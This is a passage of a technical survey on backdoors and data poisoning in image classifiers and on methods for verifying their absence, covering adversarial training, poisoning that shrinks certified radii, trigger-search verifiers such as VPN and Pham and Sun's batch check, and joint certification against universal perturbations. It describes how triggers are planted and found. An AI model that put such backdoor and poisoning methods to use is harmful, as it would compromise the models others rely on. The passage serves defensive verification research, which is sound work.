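| MNIST | 0% → 93.4% | 17.2% → 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% → 48.9% | 64.1% → 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% → 18.4% | 3.9% → 65.4% |

A training method that keeps interval bounds tight produced an MNIST network with 84.1% certified robustness. The backdoor succeeded 92.4% of the time on this network, compared with 36.3% after normal training, which makes it close to a practical example of the backdoored toy network. The certificates and the backdoor are compatible because the network was trained with ε = 0.4, while a sticker that turns black pixels white changes them by 1.

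Weng and colleagues suggest that a robust network ignores faint pixel patterns and relies on clear, stable features. A sticker that always appears with the same label is such a feature. NeurIPS's meta-review of the paper (2020) favoured the narrower claim that robust models tend to learn triggers that agree with the image's label because they rely on different features. This claim does not address attacks that also change the labels.

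A year later, the experiments in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) suggested the opposite. At four levels of poisoning, the backdoor succeeded every time after normal training and at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. At the lowest level, with 5% of the data corrupted, the adversarially trained network got 7% of its training examples wrong, compared with 1% for the normal network. The adversarially trained network may simply have failed to learn the poisoned examples.

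Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, offer the best explanation so far for such conflicting results, which is that much depends on the set S. They first trained CIFAR-10 networks against brightness changes of limited size to every pixel, on data that contained a small checkerboard trigger. Backdoor success rose as the limit increased, and was still 100% at about 12 of 255 brightness steps. At 16 steps it fell to almost zero, but ordinary accuracy dropped to about 70%. Training against a different S, made up of slight shifts in pixel position, worked much better, reducing backdoor success to 3.03% with an accuracy of 84.21%. Random shifts that lowered accuracy by about the same amount left backdoor success at 44.98%, so the adversarial choice of shifts mattered.

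The ranking reversed for a trigger that blends a faint picture into the whole image. Training against brightness changes of only 4 steps cut backdoor success from 98.47% to 4.56%, while training against shifts did not work well. A defender usually doesn't know the trigger, so Gao and colleagues combined both kinds of alteration. This cut average backdoor success across seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.24% to 2.44%, but it also lowered average accuracy from 94.41% to 81.60%. The journal version of *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* still concludes that training with the common perturbations works only against certain trigger patterns.

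Later attacks support that caution. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) introduces a backdoor called Grond. On three network architectures, adversarial training made the networks much more robust to gradient attacks but did not reduce Grond's success rate, even though Grond's trigger is itself a kind of adversarial perturbation. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarizes five empirical papers on the subject as finding that robustness to some adversarial attacks may make a model more vulnerable to backdoors.

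Robust networks can also have triggers that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tests five adversarially trained ImageNet networks from a public source. In those trained for small radii, one search method consistently found small triggers with success rates above 70%. At the largest radius, it needed a trigger too big to count as valid. With another type of trigger, success fell to 20% on one of the robust networks. Adversarial training helped somewhat but noticeably reduced accuracy, and more robustness did not reliably mean fewer triggers.

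Robust training can produce something like a backdoor trigger. Fast adversarial training saves time by using a one-step attack, but sometimes the network learns to resist only that attack. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a CIFAR-10 network, trained on clean data, that had 76.62% accuracy under the one-step attack and 0.00% under a ten-step attack. They argue that the one-step perturbations had come to contain a pattern for each class, which the network used as a shortcut. Unlike a true backdoor trigger, the pattern leads to the correct label rather than one an attacker wants.

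Taken together, these experiments do not support a general rule in either direction.

### Poisoned data that shrink the certified radius

Poisoning can also attack the robustness guarantee itself. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, built such an attack against randomized smoothing, a way of certifying networks that are too large for exact verifiers. The method adds random Gaussian noise to an input many times and returns the label that the network gives most often. If the winning label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the answer cannot change within the radius

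r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and r is a straight-line distance. With σ = 0.25, a 98% to 2% majority gives a radius of about 0.51, and a 60% to 40% majority gives about 0.06. The probabilities are estimated by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high confidence but not certainty.

The attacker wants a dataset that makes these radii small, even if the developer uses a robust training method. This leads to one optimisation inside another:

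minimise over u the value R(θ*), where θ* minimises L_robust on the clean data together with the poisoned images u.

R is the average certified radius for one class. The attacker may alter only training images of that class, must keep their labels, and may change no pixel by more than 3% of the brightness range on CIFAR-10 or 10% on MNIST. With ships as the target class and σ = 0.25, the CIFAR-10 results were:

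| Robust training method | Average radius, clean → poisoned | Certified accuracy, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images | 0.521 → 0.059 | 85.76% → 26.84% |
| MACER, which maximises the radius directly | 0.593 → 0.379 | 83.84% → 72.41% |
| SmoothAdv, which adds adversarial training | 0.504 → 0.271 | 78.76% → 55.78% |

The attack makes the network more fragile, and the poisoned network's certificates are still correct. For the network trained on noisy images, a gradient attack on the smoothed classifier needed an average change of 1.754 on clean data and 0.132 after poisoning. A developer who measures the radius for each class on clean images would therefore notice the damage, though an average over all ten classes would hide much of it.

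Poison designed for normal training had little effect when the developer trained on noisy images. It cut accuracy on the target class from 92.71% to 0.36% under normal training, but only from 88.84% to 88.38% under training with noise. The attacker therefore has to plan for robust training, but not for the exact method, since poison optimised against one of the three robust training methods also worked against the other two. Mehra and colleagues did not try ImageNet because the nested optimisation needed too much computation.

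For a linear classifier with one input, the best attack under a small budget provably moves every training example of the target class away from the other class by the full permitted amount. The nearest-mean learner behaves the same way. If an attacker lowers both B examples by 0.1, the boundary moves from 0.50 to 0.45. A clean input at 0.2 keeps its label B, but its robust radius shrinks from 0.30 to 0.25.

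Later work on poisoning and robust training has studied "unlearnable" data, in which small changes to all the training images stop a model from learning to classify clean images. According to Zhao and colleagues, one group showed that adversarial changes to the training images weaken this attack, and another then designed unlearnable data to withstand adversarial training.

To guarantee a radius despite poisoning, a developer needs a formula in which the data and the input vary together:

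for every D′ in 𝒟 and every x′ with ‖x′ − x0‖∞ ≤ ε, f_A(D′)(x′) = f_A(D)(x0).

In the nearest-mean example, the input 0.8 is 0.3 away from the clean model's boundary. If an attacker may also move one training example, the boundary can reach 0.725, so the joint guarantee holds only for radii below 0.075. *FullCert* (2024) presents a method for certifying training and inference together.

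## Searching for a trigger with a standard verifier

In VPN, Sun and colleagues search for a trigger by guessing and checking, using a standard verifier that handles one image at a time. The verifier finds pixel values that change the label of one image, and the program then tries the same values on other images. The method works with any verifier that returns concrete counterexamples, so it needs no new solver.

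Most other trigger detectors rely on gradient descent or statistics. Neural Cleanse, one of the best known, flags a model if images need much smaller changes to reach one label than to reach the others. Such methods may find a trigger, but they cannot prove that a model has none. Sun and colleagues designed VPN both to find triggers and to prove their absence.

### What counts as a poisoned model

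VPN counts a network f as poisoned if the trigger formula from the previous section holds for some target label t. T is a finite set of test images that f classifies correctly, and the change p pastes the same patch at the same position on every image.

The relaxed version, which tolerates k misses, requires a subset T′ of T such that

|T| − |T′| = k and, for every x in T′, f(p(x)) = t,

where the vertical bars stand for the number of images in a set. With 16 images, k = 1 means that the patch has to work on 15 of them, or about 94%, and k = 8 means that it has to work on half.

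Both versions cover only the images in T. A patch that works on all 16 might fail on most of the images the network later receives, so estimating its attack success rate requires a larger, separate test set. The definition also allows T to include images that already have the target label.

### The search

VPN's outer algorithm goes through the images in T one by one. For each image, it tries every position of the patch with every label and passes each combination to an inner algorithm, which returns either a trigger or "invalid". The search ends if the inner algorithm returns a trigger. If every combination for an image is invalid, the outer algorithm adds one to a counter. Once the counter exceeds k, it classifies the model as "poisoning free".

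The inner algorithm works on one image x, one patch position and one label t:

1. It replaces the pixels under the patch with unknowns, which may take any valid brightness, and leaves the rest of x as it is.
2. It asks the verifier for values of the unknowns that make the network answer t. If the verifier proves that there are none, the algorithm returns "invalid".
3. Otherwise it pastes the values it got onto every image in T and counts the misses. If there are no more than k, it returns the values as a trigger.
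4. If there are more, it adds a constraint that rules out exactly these values and goes back to step 2. When it runs out of time, it returns "invalid".

The query in step 2 resembles a local robustness query with a different set of allowed inputs. For a 28 × 28 digit image with a 3 × 3 patch, the nine patch pixels can take any brightness value and the other 775 pixels stay fixed.

Sun and colleagues used two existing solvers, Marabou and nnenum. Given enough time, nnenum can settle any such query about a ReLU network, according to a public copy of its code (verivital's *nnenum*). If a solver returns the answer that no patch exists, the user has to trust that result.

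A 3 × 3 patch fits on a 28 × 28 image in 676 positions, so testing each position with each of ten labels takes 6,760 queries. If each query ran to a 1,800-second limit, one image would take 141 days on a single machine, although many machines could share the work.

The counter relies on the earlier argument about k + 1 resistant images, except that these images may be vulnerable to some patches, as long as each of those patches has failed the test on T. The argument requires a proof for each of the k + 1 images, and the pseudocode does not always provide one.

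### Results on poisoned networks

Sun and colleagues trained six poisoned networks. Four were the digit networks described earlier, in which a white square leads to the label 7. The other two classified photographs of German traffic signs into 43 classes. Their trigger was a Firefox logo in the top left corner, and their target label was "turn right".

| Network | Size | Accuracy on clean images | Success of the planted trigger |
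|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected 1 | 10 layers of 10 units | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Digits, fully connected 2 | 10 layers of 20 units | 95.0% | 99.1% |
| Digits, convolutional 1 | 75,242 parameters | 97.8% | 99.0% |
| Digits, convolutional 2 | 746,138 parameters | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| Traffic signs 1 | 139,515 parameters | 97.8% | 100% |
| Traffic signs 2 | 494,251 parameters | 98.11% | 100% |

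(In a fully connected network every unit receives input from all units in the layer before. A convolutional network scans the image with small filters, which suits pictures better.)

For the digits, they ran the search only on the two fully connected networks. Marabou was the solver, T contained 16 arbitrarily chosen images, the patch was 3 × 3 pixels and the inner algorithm had 1,800 seconds for each combination. They present four of the patches that the search found, three from the first network and one from the second, and they tested each patch on all four digit networks. The table gives the share of test images that the network then labeled 7:

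| Patch | Found on | Fully connected 1 | Fully connected 2 | Convolutional 1 | Convolutional 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | fully connected 1 | 95.7% | 85.8% | 57.9% | 39.9% |
| b | fully connected 1 | 96.7% | 94.0% | 74.5% | 68.6% |
| c | fully connected 1 | 96.7% | 93.7% | 64.4% | 80.1% |
| d | fully connected 2 | 97.3% | 94.7% | 70.2% | 81.1% |

The patches do not have to match the planted square in brightness or even in position. A network trained on one trigger evidently also responds to others, and VPN accepts any trigger that works.

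These rates seem to include images that already showed a 7, about a tenth of the test set. If all of those kept their label, then even at the lowest rate, 39.9%, the patch changed the label of about a third of the other digits, which is still far too many for a patch of nine pixels.

Marabou could not handle the two traffic-sign networks, so Sun and colleagues switched to nnenum. nnenum took 5,108 seconds (85 minutes) to return a patch for the smaller network. With the patch added, that network classified more than 30% of the test images as "turn right", and the larger one classified 60% that way. The logo planted in the training data works every time on both networks, so the search found a much weaker trigger.

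### Fifteen permitted misses out of sixteen

In the digit experiments, Sun and colleagues set k to |T| − 1, or 15, which they describe as a setting for testing purposes. A patch then has to work on only one of the 16 images. The values the verifier returns in step 2 already work on the image x, so they always pass step 3. The algorithm therefore never reaches step 4, and the verifier never has to handle a second image.

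With this setting, VPN is a patch attack on a single image, followed by ordinary testing. Pham and Sun, who developed a different method for checking triggers, warn that a sample of one image will "very likely" yield a successful attack, because changing a few pixels is often enough to fool a network. A patch that fools the network on only one image would satisfy the formal condition as well as a real trigger would.

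The success rates in the table come from running the networks on test images outside T. They are good evidence that these four patches work, but they do not depend on formal proof. Sun and colleagues do not compare VPN with a gradient search, which could also have proposed patches for testing. They do not report how many patches their search returned, so these four may be the best of a larger number.

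Sun and colleagues changed the wording of their claim during 2022. In the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, which a formal methods workshop accepted in June, they wrote that the counterexamples "constitute the triggers". In an August preprint, they called the counterexamples "potential triggers that we validate through testing". The later wording describes the experiments more accurately.

Taken literally, the condition with k = |T| − 1 is weaker still, because every network satisfies it. The condition requires a patch to succeed on only one image, and a patch that copies the pixels it covers succeeds when the target is the label the network already gives that image. The outer algorithm tries every label, so it could return such a patch as a trigger even for a perfect classifier. The published patches do change many labels, so the experiments presumably avoided this case. Pham and Sun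 exclude it by removing from each check the images that already have the target label and those that the network misclassifies.

### Excluding one patch at a time

A stricter k would make step 4 necessary, but that step has its own problem. In the fragile toy network from the previous section, no single value of x2 changes both test inputs, (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5), from class B to class A. Suppose VPN searches for such a value, starting from (0, 0.5) and allowing no misses.

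Any x2 below 0.45 makes the network classify this first input as A. If the verifier returns 0.4, VPN tests 0.4 on the other input, gets B, and excludes 0.4. The verifier may then return 0.39, then 0.391. Infinitely many values lie below 0.45 and all of them fail on the second input, but each round excludes only one, so the search never ends. A person can see from the formula that there is no trigger.

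Real images store each pixel as one of 256 brightness levels, so the number of possible patches is finite. This would help a lot with a single pixel, since only 115 levels lie below 0.45. But a 3 × 3 grey patch has 256⁹ combinations, or about 5 × 10²¹, which is too many for any computer to rule out one by one.

Excluding whole regions would be more efficient, but the pseudocode has no step for this. In the toy example, a second query can prove that the input (1, 0.5) keeps the label B for every x2 between 0 and 0.45. VPN could then rule out that entire range at once, and the next query for the first input would have no solution.

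Image files store only discrete brightness levels, but solvers such as Marabou and nnenum treat pixels as real numbers, so they may return a patch that no file can store exactly. Wurm constructs a small network on which a patch value of 0.5 gives the target label, while 0 and 1 do not. If a pixel could only be 0 or 1, a solver that returned 0.5 would have found a trigger that nobody could use. Wurm makes this point about gradient searches, but it applies equally to these solvers. With 256 levels the gaps are much smaller, and a user can guard against the problem by rounding each patch and testing it again.

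### Timeouts that count as proofs

In the pseudocode, the inner algorithm returns "invalid" both when the verifier has proved that no suitable values remain and when time has run out. The outer algorithm treats these cases alike, so enough timeouts can push the counter above k, and VPN will declare a model poisoning free without having proved that it is.

This can give a wrong answer even for a network with a perfect backdoor. In the backdoored toy network, for example, setting x2 to 1 makes the network classify every input as A. Suppose T contains the network's two B inputs, (0.2, 0) and (0.1, 0), the patch covers only x2, and the target label is A with no misses permitted.

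VPN starts with (0.2, 0), which the network classifies as A once x2 exceeds 0.93. For the other input, x2 must exceed 0.94. The verifier can return 0.935, then 0.936, then 0.9361, and keep returning values between 0.93 and 0.94 until time runs out. The inner algorithm then returns "invalid", the counter rises to 1, exceeding k = 0, and VPN labels the network poisoning free. In practice a solver might well return 1 on its first attempt, but the algorithm does not guarantee this.

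The problem is worse for an image's own label. The verifier can never prove in step 2 that no values remain for that label, because the original pixels and all values close to them already produce it. If these patches fail the test on T, VPN excludes them one at a time, so the inner algorithm can only return a trigger or time out. If the program follows the pseudocode and pixels are real numbers, every "poisoning free" answer therefore depends on timeouts.

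Skipping each image's own label would fix this problem but create another. Suppose the first image in T is a 3 and k is 0. After ruling out the other nine labels for this image, VPN would stop and report that the model is poisoning free, without checking whether some patch turns all the other digits into a 3. A correct version needs a separate counter for each target label that counts only images with a different label.

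VPN also needs a third answer, "unknown", which Pham and Sun's program returns when it has found no trigger but could not decide every patch position. VPN could do the same, and raise the counter only when the verifier has proved every query for an image. The answer "poisoning free" would then be sound, though probably much rarer. Sun and colleagues have published their examples as open source, and the actual program may handle timeouts more carefully than the pseudocode does.

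None of this affects the triggers that VPN finds, because a user can test a patch, however VPN found it, by pasting it onto a thousand images and counting the labels the network assigns.

### Triggers in clean networks

Sun and colleagues also trained the four digit-recognition networks on clean data and repeated the experiment. If a model had no backdoor, they expected VPN to prove it, but the search again found triggers. One patch found in the smaller fully connected network made that network label 57.3% of the test images as 2 and the larger one label 68.2% as 2, although only about a tenth of the images show a 2. VPN did not return "poisoning free" in any experiment they report, on clean or poisoned networks.

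Pham and Sun were similarly surprised when their method found triggers for the labels 2 and 5 in a small digit network trained on clean data. Both triggers met the required success rate of 80%. Pham and Sun suggest that these triggers may be related to universal perturbations.

A patch's success rate alone does not separate poisoned networks from clean ones. On the fully connected digit networks, patches from poisoned models succeeded at least 85.8% of the time, compared with at most 68.2% for clean models. But the patch for the poisoned traffic-sign network had a reported success rate of only "more than 30%". If the figure was close to 30%, it was just over half the rate of the clean digit network's patch, and any threshold high enough to clear the clean network would have cleared the poisoned one too. A fair threshold would have to account for the difference between digit and traffic-sign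 images, but five digit patches and one traffic-sign patch are too few to set one.

The patches from the clean networks also differed in that they did not work on the convolutional networks. Sun and colleagues think that a trigger in a clean model depends more on the network's structure, whereas poisoned data can train networks of any structure to respond to the same trigger. If this is right, a patch that works across several structures would be a sign of poisoned data. The idea is plausible, but the evidence comes from one collection of digits.

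### From a small network to a large one

VPN also uses the transfer of triggers to handle networks that are too large for the verifier. The user trains a smaller network on the same data and runs the search on that. If the data contain a trigger, both networks will probably have learned to respond to it. The user then pastes the patch found with the small network onto test images and runs the large network on them.

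The convolutional columns of the digit table and the 60% for traffic signs come from this procedure. It extends the verifier's use to larger networks, but only modestly in these experiments. The largest network Sun and colleagues test has about 746,000 parameters, although they write of analysing state-of-the-art models, and the verification competition includes a network with 138 million. These results don't show whether a patch from a tiny network would still work on one that large.

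When the patch does work, the conclusion holds no matter how closely the two networks resemble each other, because the last step measures the success rate on the large network itself. The small network only supplies a candidate patch.

A proof that the small network has no trigger, however, covers only the small network. For example, a simpler version of the backdoored toy network might answer A if x1 is above 0.5 and B otherwise. This version agrees with the backdoored network on all four clean inputs but ignores x2, so a verifier can immediately prove that no value of x2 changes any label. The proof is correct, but the backdoored network still answers A whenever x2 is 1.

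This could easily happen with real networks. A dishonest supplier may have edited the large network's weights by hand or built the backdoor into its architecture, in which case the training data contain no trace of it. The supplier may also hand over a clean dataset instead of the one used for training. A small network may not have the capacity to learn the trigger, and searching it will miss triggers that depend on the large network's structure. So even if a patch fails on the large network, that network may still have a backdoor that a different patch would activate.

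Sun and colleagues acknowledge this gap and propose two ways to close it, but tried neither. The first uses existing theory on how attacks transfer between models to calculate when a proof for the small network would also hold for the large one. The second derives the small network from the large one by abstraction, instead of training it separately. If the small network's outputs are guaranteed to bound those of the large network on every input, a suitable proof carries over. If the bound is too loose and the proof fails, the verifier refines the small network and tries again, much as it refines an over-approximation in a local robustness check.

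## Proving that no single trigger works on many images

VPN rules out failed patches one at a time, so its search may never end. Pham and Sun instead describe, for each image, all the patches that might make the network output the target label, and then check whether any patch fits the description for every image. If none does, no single trigger works on all of those images.

### One constraint per image

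The check takes a batch of K images, a target label t and a patch size. For a 3 × 3 patch at a given position, the unknowns are the nine pixel values v1 to v9, each within the valid brightness range. All K images share these unknowns. For each image x, the program builds a constraint C_x with three parts:

- The pixels under the patch equal v1 to v9, and all other pixels keep their values from x.
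- Every unit of the network stays within its linear bounds, which the program computes with DeepPoly.
- The score for t is higher than the score for every other label.

Every patch that sends x to t satisfies C_x, but some patches that fail may satisfy it too, because the bounds are an over-approximation. A general-purpose solver looks for patch values that satisfy all K constraints at once. If it proves that no such values exist at any position, no patch of this size sends the whole batch to t, and the program returns "safe".

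If the solver finds values, the program pastes them onto the images as a patch and runs the network. If the patch works on the whole batch, it is a trigger and the result is "unsafe". Otherwise, a numerical optimiser searches for a better patch at the same position by reducing the total shortfall in the score for t. If the optimiser also fails, the position stays undecided. A batch with an undecided position and no trigger gets the result "unknown".

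The program can often skip the solver. If the highest possible score for t on some image is no higher than the lowest possible score for another label, no patch at this position works on that image, so the program moves on to the next position. It needs only one such image per position, and the image can differ between positions.

In the fragile toy network from earlier, the first input gets label A only if x2 is below 0.45 and the second only if x2 is above 0.55, so no patch on x2 works on both. Linear bounds are too loose to prove this directly, because they give the conditions x2 < 0.9 and x2 > 0.1, which overlap, and the answer is "unknown". Splitting the range of x2 at 0.5 would make the proof possible, because the second input provably keeps label B in the lower half and the first keeps it in the upper half. Pham and Sun's program doesn't split ranges this way, although they mention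 that such refinement could improve precision.

### From batches to a success rate

Proving a batch of K images safe rules out only triggers that work on all K of them, and real triggers usually fail on a few images. Pham and Sun therefore test many random batches. If a trigger has a success rate of at least θ, it works on every image in a random batch with probability at least θ^K, so the program can prove at most a fraction 1 − θ^K of all batches safe. If it proves a clearly larger fraction of the tested batches safe, such a trigger is very unlikely to exist.

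With K = 5 and θ = 0.9, θ^K is 0.590 and the limit is 0.4095. To decide whether the true share of safe batches is above or below this limit, Pham and Sun use a sequential probability ratio test, which keeps drawing batches until the evidence is strong enough. It compares two values slightly above and below the limit, p0 = 0.4195 and p1 = 0.3995, which lie at a distance δ = 0.01 from it. After n batches, z of them safe, the test computes

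R = (p1/p0)^z · ((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))^(n−z).

It accepts that there is no trigger once R ≤ β/(1 − α), and returns "unknown" once R ≥ (1 − β)/α. The permitted error rates α and β are both 0.01, so the threshold for accepting is about 0.0101. Each safe batch multiplies R by 0.9523, and any other batch multiplies it by 1.0345. If every batch is safe, R falls below the threshold for accepting after 95 batches.

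Pham and Sun report exactly 95 rounds for label 0 on a network with three layers of ten ReLU units. Label 8 took 98 rounds, label 3 took 100, label 5 took 117 and label 2 took 188. By the same formula, 2, 3, 13 and 55 of their batches, respectively, were not proven safe. Even for label 2, the program proved 133 of 188 batches (71%) safe, whereas it could have proved only about 41% safe if a trigger worked on 90% of images.

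The number of rounds depends heavily on K and θ. The table gives the minimum for each of the four settings that Pham and Sun tried, together with the average time per label on a network with five layers of 50 ReLU units.

| K | θ | Highest share of safe batches if a trigger exists | Fewest rounds | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.410 | 95 | 342 min |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.651 | 150 | 494 min |
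| 5 | 0.8 | 0.672 | 155 | 552 min |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.893 | 206 | 600 min (time limit) |

In the first three settings, rounds averaged between 3.3 and 3.6 minutes. At that speed, 206 rounds would take more than eleven hours, which helps explain why the last setting reached the ten-hour limit.

The sequential test needs 95 batches because p0 and p1 are so close together. A test that fixed the number of batches in advance could use only six. If a 90% trigger existed, the chance of proving six random batches of five images safe would be at most 0.4095⁶, or about 0.5%, so accepting only if all six were safe would keep the error below 1%. With δ = 0.1, the sequential test would need only ten safe batches, but the 1% error rate would strictly apply only to triggers with a success rate above about 93%, compared with 90.3% for δ = 0.01.

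A guarantee without statistics would need far more batches. Proving a batch safe shows that any trigger fails on at least one of its images, so each additional safe batch that shares no images with the others proves at least one more failure. A trigger that works on at least 90% of 10,000 images can fail on up to 1,000 of them, so to rule it out, the program would have to prove 1,001 such batches safe.

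Larger batches are easier to prove safe, because a trigger has to work on more images at once, but each proof is weaker evidence. With only one image per batch (K = 1), the program will usually find a patch that works, and the test ends in "unknown". Raising K from 5 to 10 at θ = 0.8 led to more proofs on a small network with sigmoid units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, but fewer on the larger ReLU network.

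### Results on clean and poisoned networks

Pham and Sun first applied the batch check, without the sequential test, to 51 digit networks trained on clean data. Forty-five were small, with three to five layers of 10 to 50 units, and six were larger, including three convolutional networks. Each batch was the first 100 test images, minus those that the network misclassified or already gave the target label. Ten target labels per network made 510 tasks, and the program proved 455 of them (89%) for 3 × 3 patches.

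All 60 tasks on the larger networks were proven. The largest of these had three layers of 1,024 units and took just under four hours. Networks with tanh units, another smooth alternative to ReLU, had the most unproven tasks, probably because DeepPoly's bounds are less precise for them.

Each of these 455 proofs rules out only a patch that works on every image in a fixed set of up to 100, so a trigger that works on all but one of those images could still exist. The sequential test gives a more useful guarantee, but Pham and Sun could run it on only six of the networks. In the best setting, K = 5 and θ = 0.9, it covered all ten labels on three networks and nine labels on a fourth. On the larger tanh network, it timed out in every setting.

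The two triggers mentioned earlier came from this experiment, on a clean network with three layers of ten tanh units. The program confirmed their success rates on the test set, so they are correct answers to the query.

Pham and Sun also trained 45 networks on poisoned data. They put a white 3 × 3 square in one corner of 20% of the training images and assigned those images a random target label. The search recovered a trigger for 33 of the networks, in 50 seconds on average, and each was exactly the planted square. They did not run the search on the other 12 networks because the poisoning had failed. Either the network gave every image the target label, or the square worked on less than 80% of the images.

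The search was easier here than it would be in practice. Pham and Sun ran it only on images for which the planted square worked, so one trigger that worked on all of them was certain to exist. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't select images this way, and the trigger would probably fail on some images in an ordinary sample.

### What the patch guarantee assumes

The user must specify the patch's size in advance, and the patch must overwrite the same pixels in every image. Pham and Sun explain how to adapt the query to some other attacks. If a backdoor affects only one class, such as photographs of one person, the program can draw its batches from that class. If the trigger blends into the image instead of replacing pixels, the first part of the constraint can describe the blending, provided its strength is known. Triggers that imitate a reflection are harder to handle, because the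 constraint would have to specify where the reflection falls.

For triggers of unknown shape, Pham and Sun suggest checking a square large enough to cover them and write that the method remains sound, but this check can miss a smaller trigger that works. Suppose a network takes three pixels as input and outputs t exactly when the second is white and the first and third match. One image is entirely black, and in another only the first and third pixels are white. Turning the second pixel white works on both images. A larger patch that also overwrites the first pixel gives it the same value in both images, so in one of them it no longer matches the third pixel and the patch fails. The program could therefore correctly prove that no such larger patch works, even though the smaller trigger does.

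The larger square is safe to use if the images agree on the extra pixels, as they mostly do in the black corners of digit images. It is also safe if, at each position, a single image rules out every patch, because some of those patches leave part of the image under them unchanged.

The statistical guarantee applies to images from the same distribution as the test set, and it holds separately for each target label. With a 1% error rate per label, the chance of at least one false "safe" result among ten labels could be as high as 10%.

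### Universal perturbations and backdoors

A universal perturbation is a single small change that an attacker adds to many images. Unlike a patch, it may alter every pixel, but none by more than ε. In *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023) treat universal attacks and backdoors together because both apply one change to many inputs. They combine linear bounds with mixed-integer programming and describe the result as the first certification method for such changes.

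Zeng and colleagues also use the results on a random batch to bound the error for the whole population of inputs, which serves the same purpose as Pham and Sun's sequential test. They report that one can accurately identify the target labels of backdoors from their certificates.

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that some backdoors behave like universal perturbations, but "by no means all". Robustness certificates do not protect against the rest, such as backdoors triggered by physical objects or by features that can occur naturally in an image. Certifying larger distances is not a simple solution, because larger changes can alter an image's correct label, as when adding a horizontal line to the top of a 1 turns it into a 7.

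For k images x_i with correct labels z_i, the quantity that these verifiers bound is the accuracy under the worst shared perturbation δ:

U = min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of the share of images with f(x_i + δ) = z_i.

If a verifier proves that U is at least 85%, no shared perturbation within ε can change the label of more than 15% of these images. This guarantee is stricter than a trigger check in one respect, because it covers changes to any wrong label, not just to one target.

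### Why separate bounds lose the link

An ordinary verifier can bound U from below by counting the images that are locally robust at radius ε. This bound is sound but often far too low, because the verifier checks each image separately and doesn't require the perturbation to be the same for all of them. For example, neither input of the fragile toy network is robust at ε = 0.1, so the count is zero, even though no shared perturbation flips both labels.

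Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, recover the link by bounding several runs of the network together. Their verifier, RACoon, starts with a linear lower bound on each image's margin,

m_i ≥ a_i + L_i·δ,

where L_i contains one slope per pixel and m_i ≥ 0 means that the image keeps its label. RACoon then takes a weighted average of these bounds, with weights λ_i that are never negative and add up to 1. If the average is at least 0 for every permitted δ, then for every δ at least one margin is at least 0. So no single perturbation fools the network on all the images.

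The lowest value of the average over all permitted perturbations has a simple formula:

Σ_i λ_i·a_i − ε·Σ_j |Σ_i λ_i·L_i[j]|,

where j runs over the pixels. Slopes with opposite signs cancel inside the absolute value, and this is how the joint bound improves on separate ones.

The fragile toy network illustrates the cancellation. Suppose the shared perturbation can change only x2, by at most 0.08. The linear bounds on the two margins are

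m_1 ≥ 0.01 + 0.5·δ and m_2 ≥ 0.01 − 0.5·δ.

Taken separately, each bound can fall to −0.03, and each input can actually change its label. Averaging the two bounds with weights of one half cancels the slopes and leaves a constant 0.01, so for any δ, at least one of the two inputs keeps label B.

RACoon chooses the weights by gradient ascent. At the same time, it tunes the slopes α of the lower ReLU bounds in all the runs to suit the joint bound rather than each image separately.

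The images have too many subsets to check them all, so RACoon first sets aside the images that an ordinary verifier proves robust. From the rest it picks a few, typically no more than ten, that came closest to being proved robust, and refines the bounds on small subsets of these. A mixed-integer program then combines the results into a bound on U. The number of binary variables it needs is proportional to the number of images times the number of labels, while an exact encoding could need one for every ReLU in every run of the network.

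Banerjee and Singh compared RACoon with separate bounds and with Zeng and colleagues' method, which links the runs only at the input. Each query used 20 random images for digits or 10 for CIFAR-10, and they averaged the results over ten queries. The table shows the proven lower bound on U for four of the 14 cases.

| Network | ε | Separate bounds | Link at the input only | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
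| Digits, standard training | 0.08 | 38.5% | 48.0% | 54.0% |
| Digits, robust training (COLT) | 0.15 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 1/255 | 52.0% | 55.0% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, robust training (IBP) | 6/255 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 39.0% |

RACoon beat the method of Zeng and colleagues by 3 to 22 percentage points across the 14 cases, and each query took less than 12 seconds. In another experiment, one shared perturbation distorted a string of 20 binary digits. For one network, the proven maximum number of misread digits fell from 11 to 3.

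### Adding branch and bound

RACoon calculates bounds but never splits an undecided ReLU. *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024) adds this step, combining joint bounds with branch and bound in two ways.

One version splits ReLUs across all the runs and computes a joint bound for every part. It gives tight bounds, but the number of parts grows quickly. If the verifier can process 1,000 parts for three images, each image gets only about ten cases, since 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. The other version splits each image's run separately, so each image gets about 333 cases. It keeps the slopes from RACoon's joint bounds and uses the splits only to raise the constants a_i.

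RABBit combines the results of both versions in a mixed-integer program. Each image has a binary variable z_i, which is 1 if the image keeps its label. For any set of images proven to have no common perturbation that changes all their labels, the program adds the constraint that their variables sum to at least 1. If this holds for each pair among three images, at least two of the three must keep their labels under any shared perturbation, even if none of them is robust by itself.

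A submission copy of *RABBit* reports experiments on eleven networks, with ten random sets of 50 images for each. Every verifier had up to 50 minutes per set. The table gives the proven lower bound on U for five of the networks.

| Network | ε | α,β-CROWN, images separate | RACoon | RABBit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small, standard training | 1/255 | 59.8% | 45.4% | 62.4% |
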